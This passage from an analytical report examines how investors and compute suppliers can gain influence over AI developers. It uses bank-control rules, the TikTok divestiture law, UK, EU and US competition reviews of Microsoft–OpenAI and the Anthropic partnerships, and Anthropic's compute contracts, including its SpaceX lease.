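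Synchrony and GE Capital supplied services to each other. The agreement lists four kinds from GE Capital: access to computer systems, the running of applications, technical support, and support outside IT. GE Capital generally had to supply each service in the same form as before the share sale and to at least the same standard, but did not have to supply more of it. Services that the contracts did not list ended.

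A tight list like this keeps the former owner out of the rest of the business, but the cap on volume could give it power over a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a cloud company sells its stake in a developer and agrees to supply compute for 18 months, up to the amount the developer was using on the day of the sale. A year later the developer needs three times as much, partly to test its next model before release. The former owner can refuse, or agree only if the developer accepts certain conditions.

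The Synchrony agreement also gave the supplier some say in how its customer ran its systems. The company receiving a service had to follow the supplier's reasonable directions on how to use it, and could not redesign its own systems in ways incompatible with the supplier's technical services. GE Capital could change a service if it thought this reasonably necessary for its own business, as long as it gave notice and tried to limit the disruption. Synchrony could keep the old version by paying any extra cost. These terms seem ordinary for a shared computer system, and would matter little at a company that had only a few months of payroll services left to move.

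#### Replaceability

Synchrony's strongest dependence seems to have been on an application called Vision+. It could not see the source code, and its right to use the application under the agreement would end with the transition period. A GE Capital committee checked Synchrony's requests for changes against GE Capital's standards and timed their release to fit with changes elsewhere in the group. The two companies promised to try to negotiate a direct arrangement between Synchrony and the outside firm behind the software.

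A similar arrangement at an AI developer could affect safety directly. If the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests ran on the former owner's software, the developer might have to wait for the former owner's next release to fix a flaw in them. The former owner would decide when the fix went out, even if it had sold all its shares.

In its 2015 order, the Federal Reserve recorded that Synchrony had developed its own systems for information technology, compliance, internal audit, capital planning and risk management. The order does not mention the services agreement. Whether a company has such systems is probably a better test of independence than the wording of a contract, because a former owner's right to withdraw a service matters much less once the company has a working replacement.

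ING dealt with replaceability by granting Capital One a perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to software and patents that the online bank used. A permanent licence gives a former owner less influence than a one-year service does, because the buyer needs nothing more from the former owner. An owner leaving an AI developer could license training code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the same way, but not compute, which somebody has to keep supplying.

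### Trade and promises that continue

Some dealings between a former owner and the company it has left are ordinary business that both sides mean to continue. In its 2012 letter, the Federal Reserve considered how large the dealings were, whether they were on market terms and non-exclusive, and whether the bank could end them without penalty. ING could keep the bonds and mortgage securities it already held from Capital One companies until they matured, but it promised not to renew or expand these dealings or start new ones, apart from deposits of up to $500,000 in total. The promises were binding, and the Board kept the right to review the relationship later.

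This kind of freeze suited a bondholder, which can wait to be repaid, but it could be damaging for a compute contract. If a cloud company that had left as an investor could not renew or enlarge its contract, the developer would have to find all its additional capacity elsewhere, and it might get worse terms or no capacity at all. A rule meant to make the developer independent could leave it short of the compute it needs for safety testing.

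The 2020 rule is more flexible because it sets yearly thresholds for trade. With 9.9 percent of the votes, ING could now do business worth just under a tenth of Capital One's revenues and expenses without triggering the trade presumption.

ING might do worse today in another respect. Capital One had promised not to run an online deposit business outside the United States and Britain for five years. The Board accepted that this limited the managers' discretion in a major policy area, but allowed it because such terms are customary when a company sells part of its business, this one covered only the type of business being sold, and Capital One had no plans for such a bank. The 2020 rule lists limits on entering new lines of business as limiting contractual rights, so, read literally, the rule would now cover ING's 9.9 percent stake.

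The carmaker General Motors (GM) had to loosen its ties to GMAC, its former finance arm, because GMAC's bank lost its exemption from the Bank Holding Company Act. The bank had been an industrial loan company, a type the Act exempts, so the Act did not apply to GM. GMAC then converted it to a commercial bank and became a bank holding company, with an approval printed in the Federal Reserve's *Legal Developments* (2009). GM now needed a ruling that it did not control GMAC, and the Federal Reserve (2009) answered its request in a March 2009 letter that set conditions.

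By then the two companies had also suspended a 2006 exclusivity agreement that was due to run until 2016, which left GM free to offer its customers loans from other lenders, according to Motor Finance. This may not have reduced GM's influence, because GM could now more easily punish GMAC by sending car buyers to another lender. Similarly, a former owner that must supply a developer with compute for ten years has less hold over it than one that can stop at a month's notice. In the ING letter, the Board asked whether the bank could leave without penalty, and an examiner should separately ask whether the former owner could do so.

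### TikTok and the ban on operational ties

Congress was much stricter about TikTok, the video app that the Chinese company ByteDance built. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 required ByteDance to sell the American business or lose access to American app stores. A sale satisfies the Act only if the President determines that it ends control from China or another country the Act treats as an adversary. The President must also determine that the sale rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former affiliates in such a country, including cooperation over the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The Act also treats a company as foreign-controlled if people or companies from such a country own at least 20 percent of it.

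President Trump determined in September 2025 that the planned deal would satisfy the Act, and the parties completed it in January 2026. According to TikTok's announcement, a joint venture now runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the Act's limit, while the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX took 15 percent each. The venture is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. TikTok's global business still handles some commercial work in the United States, including advertising and online shopping, and ensures that the American app works with the app elsewhere.

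Retraining the algorithm under the venture's own control may resolve the concern that ByteDance could steer what Americans see. The advertising and compatibility work is harder to reconcile with a ban on any operational relationship, since both require regular dealings between the venture and ByteDance. But the Act leaves the decision to the President, who can let a deal through by reading the ban generously.

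Bank law would treat this exit differently. The Board would presume that ByteDance still had control until January 2028, because it controlled the business until January 2026 and kept more than 15 percent, and no other investor has half. If ByteDance had sold down to 4 percent, its continuing work for the venture would not create a presumption of control based on business ties. The TikTok law, by contrast, bans operational ties even for a former owner with no shares. If a similar law applied to a cloud company selling its stake in an AI developer, the developer would have to move all its work to other suppliers before the sale could go through.

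### Selling down from 26 percent to 4.9

Suppose a cloud company owns 26 percent of a developer's only class of voting shares and supplies compute that makes up 30 percent of the developer's yearly expenses. The cloud company sells shares in stages, all within two years, while the cloud contract stays the same size and on market terms. It has no directors or shared managers at the developer, no warrants and no limiting contractual rights, and its executives own no shares in the developer. No other shareholder has half of the votes.

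| Cloud company's stake | Presumption based on recent control | Trade needed for a presumption | Result under the bank rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | Not needed | Not needed | Control, which the company cannot rebut |
| 16 percent | Yes, for two years | 2 percent of revenues or expenses | Board presumes control on both grounds |
| 12 percent | No | 5 percent | Board presumes control because of trade |
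| 6 percent | No | 10 percent | Board presumes control because of trade |
| 4.9 percent | No | None | Board presumes no control |

At 16 percent, the company faces two separate presumptions of control. Cutting the contract to 1 percent of the developer's expenses would end the trade presumption, but the divestiture presumption would remain until two years after the company last had control. If the company kept the contract, waiting out the two years would end only the divestiture presumption. A new majority shareholder would also help only with the divestiture presumption, because the Board refused to make a similar exception for trade.

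The two years may also start later than the company expects, because they run from the last time it had control. If the Board decided that the cloud contract had given the company a controlling influence with a 16 percent stake, control would not have ended when the stake fell below 25 percent, and the two years would not yet have begun.

Selling down to 12 percent removes the divestiture presumption at once, even if the investor held 26 percent the week before. The cloud contract still raises a presumption of control, because it is six times the threshold for a 12 percent stake and three times the threshold for a 6 percent stake. If the developer's expenses are $1 billion a year, the contract is worth $300 million, and it would have to fall below $50 million at 12 percent or $100 million at 6 percent to avoid the presumption.

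The company can instead sell another 1.1 percent of the developer. Once its stake is below 5 percent, none of the trade thresholds apply, and the statutory presumption against control does. The developer still depends on the company for as much compute as it did when the company held 26 percent.

There is a case for drawing the line at 5 percent. Congress chose that figure, and a supplier with hardly any votes is in much the same position as other large suppliers, which bank law mostly leaves alone. The case is weaker for a supplier that had 26 percent a few months ago, because the managers and systems from that time may still be in place. The older policy statements would support an examiner who considered that history, but they cannot override a presumption in the statute. The Board would need its own evidence, such as messages showing that the cloud company used the contract to change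 a model's release date.

The order of events could also matter, because an earlier finding of controlling influence removes the protection that a company below 5 percent otherwise has in other proceedings under the Act. A finding made while the cloud company still had 6 percent could therefore count against it after it sold down to 4.9 percent. If the Board waited until after the last sale, it would have to start from the presumption that the company did not have control.

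## How competition authorities judged the investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

Competition authorities have directly judged some investors in AI developers, whereas bank law can only illustrate how a regulator might judge them. These authorities review mergers, and a large investment can count as a merger if it gives the investor enough power over the company. Authorities in Britain, Germany and the EU have considered whether Microsoft's ties to OpenAI gave it that much power, and the British authority also examined Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic.

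### The British and EU tests

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review an acquisition that gives an investor any of three levels of control over a company. Full legal control normally means a majority of the votes. De facto control means that an investor without a majority can in practice determine the company's policy. Material influence, the lowest level, requires only that the investor can materially influence that policy. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) defines policy as how a company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives.

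A property company that owns 30 percent of a cinema chain and can veto the chain's annual budget has material influence, because the managers must take its wishes into account. If the other shareholders rarely vote and the managers adopt whatever budget the property company sends them, it probably has de facto control.

The CMA can review a move from one level of control to the next as well as a first acquisition. But it sees no clear line between material influence and de facto control, and it accepts that material influence can range from fairly low to very high. An investor's influence can therefore grow substantially without giving the authority anything new to review.

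Controlling influence in US bank law is closer to material influence than to de facto control, because it does not require the power to determine outcomes. An investor with a high degree of material influence under British law might well have a controlling influence under the US bank test.

Under British law, the CMA considers customer and supplier relationships as well as votes and board seats. It also considers loans that give the lender more rights than it needs to protect its money. In AI cases it has looked at commitments to buy compute, agreements to distribute models and the prospect of working together in future. It asks whether such an arrangement makes the developer so dependent that the other company can influence or control the developer's commercial policy.

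The EU Merger Regulation sets a single threshold. An investor controls a company if it can exercise decisive influence over it through rights, contracts or any other means, and the change of control must be lasting. A shareholder can have decisive influence if it can veto strategic decisions such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers, even if it cannot push through its own decisions. The property company's budget veto might therefore amount to control under EU law but only to material influence under UK law.

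The European Commission's guidance accepts that economic dependence can amount to control, but only in exceptional cases, such as when very important long-term supply contracts, or credit from a supplier or customer, are combined with structural links between the companies. A brewery that supplies all of a pub's beer under a ten-year contract would not control the pub through that contract alone. If the brewery had also lent the pub most of its capital and owned a fifth of its shares, the Commission could argue that it had control.

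### How Microsoft's influence grew without a review

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. When it joined another funding round in October 2024, it had put in more than $13 billion and was the largest investor.

The CMA believes Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI with its 2019 investment. It did not investigate at the time because the AI industry was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the authority a briefing note about its new agreements. The authority again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new agreements had not changed that.

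The CMA investigated too late to review what had happened in 2019. It generally has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth inquiry, starting from completion or from when the important facts become known, whichever is later. The only remaining question was whether Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control.

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly promised a job to anyone who came. On November 21 OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. These events prompted the CMA to open its investigation into Microsoft's partnership with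 OpenAI on December 8.

### The evidence on investment and governance

The CMA required both companies to supply information, and it read their internal documents about the events of November 2023, the negotiation of the 2023 agreements and how the partnership worked afterwards. The published decision omits most of the documents' contents to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check much of the evidence.

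The two companies' statements also need some care. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but denied de facto control. It risked little by admitting this, because the CMA could no longer act on material influence. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or de facto control. In September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position on five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft's interests were at stake, which gave it a reason to complain. The internal documents are better evidence because most were not written for a regulator.

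Microsoft had few formal governance rights. Its voting rights gave it the usual protections of a financial investor, and a company owned by the nonprofit managed OpenAI. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat on the board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

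In practice Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to considerably influence commercial policy. The CMA treated this as evidence of a high degree of influence. But it found that OpenAI's financial dependence on Microsoft had fallen. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

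### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

Microsoft did not help to remove Altman. The board did not consult Microsoft and told it less than an hour before the announcement. The CMA found that the reasons for the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board and dealt mainly with Altman and other OpenAI executives.

Altman's return to OpenAI was a closer question. The CMA accepted that he might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support. But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition themselves, and their threat to leave also put pressure on the board. Microsoft heard about the proposed new directors through Altman, and its views were not decisive. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven the events.

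That conclusion fits the legal test, under which control depends on who determined the outcome, but it is less reassuring about the board. Microsoft's job offer made it much easier for hundreds of employees to threaten to resign, because they could have moved together to a company that already had the chips and a licence to most of OpenAI's technology. An investor can offer jobs without a vote, a board seat or a contractual veto, and none of the presumptions in the US bank rule covers such an offer.

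### Compute and intellectual property

For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI and could weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, although the published text omits what Microsoft did.

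On January 21, 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had loosened the arrangement. It now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could buy from others if Microsoft could not meet its needs. Microsoft had also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This enabled Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned to start by spending $100 billion on data centers. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still exert a high degree of influence through compute, but that OpenAI relied on it less.

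Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The licence excluded some technology, including anything related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI could still use its own technology, subject to some contractual restrictions. The evidence on how Microsoft used its position is mixed. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The talks came to nothing, and the company built its own product on OpenAI's API. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for that deal to go ahead.

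Microsoft cited OpenAI's deal with Apple as proof that OpenAI was independent, but a deal that Microsoft did not mind shows little about what would have happened if it had objected. ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023, is better evidence because, as Microsoft noted, it was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

### Why this fell short of de facto control

The CMA decided on March 5, 2025, and published the full text of its decision on April 15. It found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. It did not find that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's commercial policy, because OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other sources of compute, new investors and commercial partners.

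In that judgment, the authority gave particular weight to the change in compute supply. It did not suggest that it would have found de facto control without the change, and the other evidence of independence was fairly strong. But the decision covers the partnership only "in its current form", and an earlier decision would have had to consider a supplier with no rivals.

Because the CMA found no change of control, it had no power to assess how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI affected competition. It had been concerned that Microsoft could restrict access to OpenAI's models for rivals in cloud services and office software. It said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

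### Restructuring and new terms since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent on a diluted basis, down from 32.5 percent before the most recent funding rounds. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, with a stake that OpenAI's board chair valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

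Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on compute, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2026) announced further changes in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reported that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract.

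| Tie | At the CMA's decision, March 2025 | After October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | No such right; OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure | Microsoft is the primary cloud partner |
| Sale of OpenAI's models | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
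| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with exceptions including AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Each pays the other | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

Almost every factor that weighed against a finding of de facto control in 2025 is stronger now. OpenAI has more funders. It completed a $122 billion round in March 2026 with SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and others, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. The round valued the company at $852 billion. If all the money had bought new shares and Microsoft had bought none, Microsoft's 27 percent stake would have fallen to about 23 percent. Since Microsoft took part, its actual stake is probably somewhat higher.

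The reasons for finding a high degree of material influence have weakened now that Microsoft no longer has exclusive supply or an exclusive licence, and OpenAI does not need Azure to reach its customers. Microsoft probably still has material influence because it is a major shareholder with a very large supply contract. However, OpenAI has also lost some bargaining power. Until 2026, several of Microsoft's rights would have ended or narrowed once OpenAI reached AGI, which strengthened OpenAI's position as its models improved. The April terms removed most of that advantage by tying payments and the licence to fixed dates.

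Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. It received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 for compute, model-building costs and revenue sharing. That was probably about 70 percent of its AI sales but less than a tenth of its total revenue, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales, disclosures show*. This makes it hard for Microsoft to threaten to cut OpenAI off.

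### The other European decisions

Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded in November 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It thought Microsoft's 2019 investment had given Microsoft competitively significant influence over OpenAI, the lowest level of influence covered by German merger law. But the threshold based on deal value requires the target to have substantial business in Germany, and OpenAI had none at the time. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. It then turned to the rules on anticompetitive agreements, which apply whether or not one company controls the other, to examine whether the exclusivity terms harmed competitors.

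The CMA closed three other cases in 2024. In May it found that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral, a French developer in which it had made a small investment, and in November it found the same for Google and Anthropic. It closed the third case on a different ground.

In September, the CMA decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet either size test for a merger review. Anthropic's British turnover was not above the £70 million threshold that applied at the time, and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25 percent. The decision therefore did not establish that Amazon's influence was small. Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly since then that its British turnover would almost certainly exceed the current threshold. The CMA would still need a recent event to review, such as a new investment that gave Amazon a higher level of control.

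### What American investigators found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, used a different power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it began a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. All three cloud companies also develop their own models.

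*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff report published in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers and in their revenue, along with "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs listed among the main terms a requirement that the developers spend large sums on their investor's cloud. The partners also shared resources and information.

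The US bank rule distinguishes rights to be consulted from rights to control a decision, but the staff did not, because they were studying competition and made no finding about control or illegal conduct.

The required spending makes the developer more dependent on the investor because it returns part of the investment to the investor as revenue and moves the developer's work onto the investor's systems. A developer that has spent several years and billions of dollars fitting its software to one cloud will find it expensive to leave, even after the obligation ends. The FTC staff thought the partnerships could affect access to inputs such as compute and engineering talent. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (statement cited in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025).

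### Dependence that builds up over time

Microsoft's history with OpenAI gives good grounds for criticising merger law. Microsoft became OpenAI's largest funder and only compute supplier without any authority deciding what that meant for competition. The partnership was too small to review in 2019, the deadline for reviewing it then passed, and the later investments did not give Microsoft a higher level of control.

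A wider test would have drawbacks, however. The British threshold is already low, and lowering it further could cover small stakes like the one in Mistral, as well as the ordinary vetoes that investors use to protect their money. The CMA recognises that these partnerships give developers access to scarce inputs and help them bring models to market faster. If every new compute contract with a shareholder could lead to a merger review, cloud companies might stop buying shares, and young developers would have to pay for compute some other way.

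Microsoft's exclusive rights have also ended, though no authority ordered it to give them up. The CMA's open investigation may have encouraged the January 2025 changes, but OpenAI's need for more compute than Microsoft could supply is enough to explain them.

The criticism is therefore more convincing on timing than on the threshold. An authority could keep the existing control thresholds and gain the power to review a deal again when an investor that already has material influence becomes the sole supplier of something essential. Companies would face uncertainty for longer, but only in relationships that had changed substantially since the original deal.

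### Safety decisions

None of these inquiries examined who decides on safety. The CMA's definition of policy is broad enough to include when a developer releases a model, which is part of its market behaviour, but the authority was looking for effects on competition. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The authority accepted that OpenAI chose its own models and research, but made no separate finding about safety work. A finding of de facto control would not have brought safety into the review, because the CMA would next have considered whether the change in control reduced competition.

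The state attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring did ask about safety, but they were examining whether a charity's assets would still serve its purpose, not applying merger law. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's told Fortune (2025) that the state had secured concessions to ensure safety would be a priority. The agreements left the nonprofit with a veto over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

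Microsoft does not hold the formal right to veto a release at OpenAI. But the nonprofit's board had the formal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and it still reversed its decision within days when the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. A board that blocked a profitable model could face the same pressure.

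## Finding out what power a compute supplier has over safety decisions

The British competition authority was studying markets, but the way it examined Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's compute is a good model for studying safety. A supplier's power depends on the terms of supply and on what the developer could do without it. Six questions cover most of this:

- What share of the developer's compute does the supplier provide?
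- How long would the developer need to replace it?
- Who can end the contract, and at what notice?
- Does supply depend on how the developer behaves?
- What must the developer pay even if it leaves the compute unused?
- Is the supplier also an investor in the developer, or a rival?

A supplier's share of a laboratory's compute and its right to end the contract mean little separately. A laboratory that buys 60 percent of its compute from a supplier that cannot end the contract for ten years may be more independent than one that buys 20 percent from a supplier that can end it next month.

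Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it had to publish a prospectus before it listed. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

### The supplier's share

Anthropic does not disclose what percentage of its compute comes from each supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An outsider can make a rough estimate from Anthropic's spending and its suppliers' revenue. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments that quarter. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out data centers, earned $5.03 billion in the same quarter from a customer it did not name. Bloomberg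 reported that the customer was Anthropic.

Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the two figures match but did not conclude that they describe the same compute. If they do, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's compute spending only a few months after it became a supplier. Its share of capacity was probably smaller, because short-term compute costs more. Its share could still grow, because once SpaceX has delivered everything Anthropic has ordered, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

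A supplier's power over safety decisions also depends on how the developer uses its compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and that serving customers took less than a third of it in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic lost a supplier, its managers would therefore have to choose what to cut, weighing safety tests against serving paying customers and developing the next model.

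### Time to replace it

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic's recent contracts fit that range. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for capacity it expects to start arriving in 2027. In August, it signed with the data-center company Nscale for capacity in West Virginia due at the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

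A developer can move to a new supplier much faster if that supplier has idle machines. SpaceX agreed to hand over an entire data center to Anthropic within a month because it had more chips than its own AI products needed. But Anthropic expects demand for compute to keep exceeding supply, so it cannot count on finding another supplier with spare chips.

An examiner should compare the time a developer needs to replace a supplier with the notice period in the supply contract. A developer that needs 12 to 18 months to replace a supplier and gets 90 days' notice would be without a replacement for 9 to 15 months, which gives the supplier power over it. The Federal Reserve's footnote about services that are difficult to replace addresses the same concern but does not compare replacement time with notice.

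Anthropic's gap may be shorter, because it has already ordered capacity for 2027 and later. But about $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting financing or a building, or are subject to termination rights that a party could already use. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this amount by September 2027, so most of that capacity will probably arrive later. SpaceX can give notice from January.

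### Exit rights and fixed payments

In September 2026 Reuters reported, from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carried the report. By November 10 the figure was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

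The two totals are not directly comparable because the newer one covers all purchase commitments and leases, many of which run to 2045. It leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). If the conditional part has not changed much since early November, roughly three quarters of the newer total is firm.

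The table lists the largest suppliers that Anthropic has named. The Google and Microsoft minimums are from the November 10 filing, as TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reported them.

| Supplier | Commitment | Who can end it | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Neither side, except after a default | Shareholder; may accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes as payment |
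| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to correct | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | Rival; probably a large customer |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Same as Google | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
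| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion, to May 2033 | Same as Google | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion, to 2033 | Not reported | None reported |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion, to 2034 | Either side can already end $34.9 billion of it | None reported |

A contract described as "non-cancelable" can bind the buyer more tightly than the seller. Reuters described the Broadcom leases as non-cancelable by either party, but the Microsoft commitment as non-cancelable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. The Microsoft description covers when Anthropic can leave but not when Microsoft can. An examiner would want to read the supplier's exit and suspension rights in the contract itself.

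Suppliers have a good reason to insist on fixed payments. According to the research group Epoch AI, a long lease gives lenders predictable income, which persuades them to pay for the chips and buildings in advance. A developer that wanted the right to stop paying during a safety pause would probably have to accept less capacity or a higher price.

### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX is the only large supplier that can leave its deal with Anthropic without giving a reason. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". On May 6 SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built it to train Grok, a chatbot that competes with Claude.

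Both companies needed the deal. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth in the first quarter but grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. xAI was reportedly using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, and SpaceX was about to go public. Musk said he was impressed by the Anthropic leaders he had met.

SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus on May 20. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while SpaceX delivered the capacity. The total was nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic said the same day that it would also use newer chips at Colossus 2, a second SpaceX data center, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

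Accounts differ on how long the lease bound the two companies. The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted let either party leave on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. Musk then wrote on X that the agreement was "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* described an initial three months followed by 90 days' notice, six months in all.

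Read literally, these accounts give minimum terms of three, nine and six months. At the full monthly price, Anthropic's firm commitment would have been at most $3.75 billion, $11.25 billion or $7.5 billion, no more than a quarter of the $45 billion headline figure. Six months seems most likely, since Musk may have included the notice period in his 180 days. He also said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed the capacity back, according to Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Hype Collides With Musk's Warning on Flagship AI Deal* (2026).

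The companies have since enlarged the deal several times. By October it was worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to receive the last of the capacity in December. Neither company can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the first agreement could end in April and the second by the end of June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

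On November 11 an X account circulated a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae reported no notice of cancellation.

### Musk's statement about harm to humanity

When the companies announced the lease, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Claude does things harmful to humanity. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) reported that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

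It is still unclear what power a compute supplier has over safety decisions. The passage from SpaceX's prospectus covers the price, the dates and the notice period. Infobae and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describe the same kinds of terms in Anthropic's prospectus and mention no clause about harm. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it did not have to file the agreements because of the 90-day exit.

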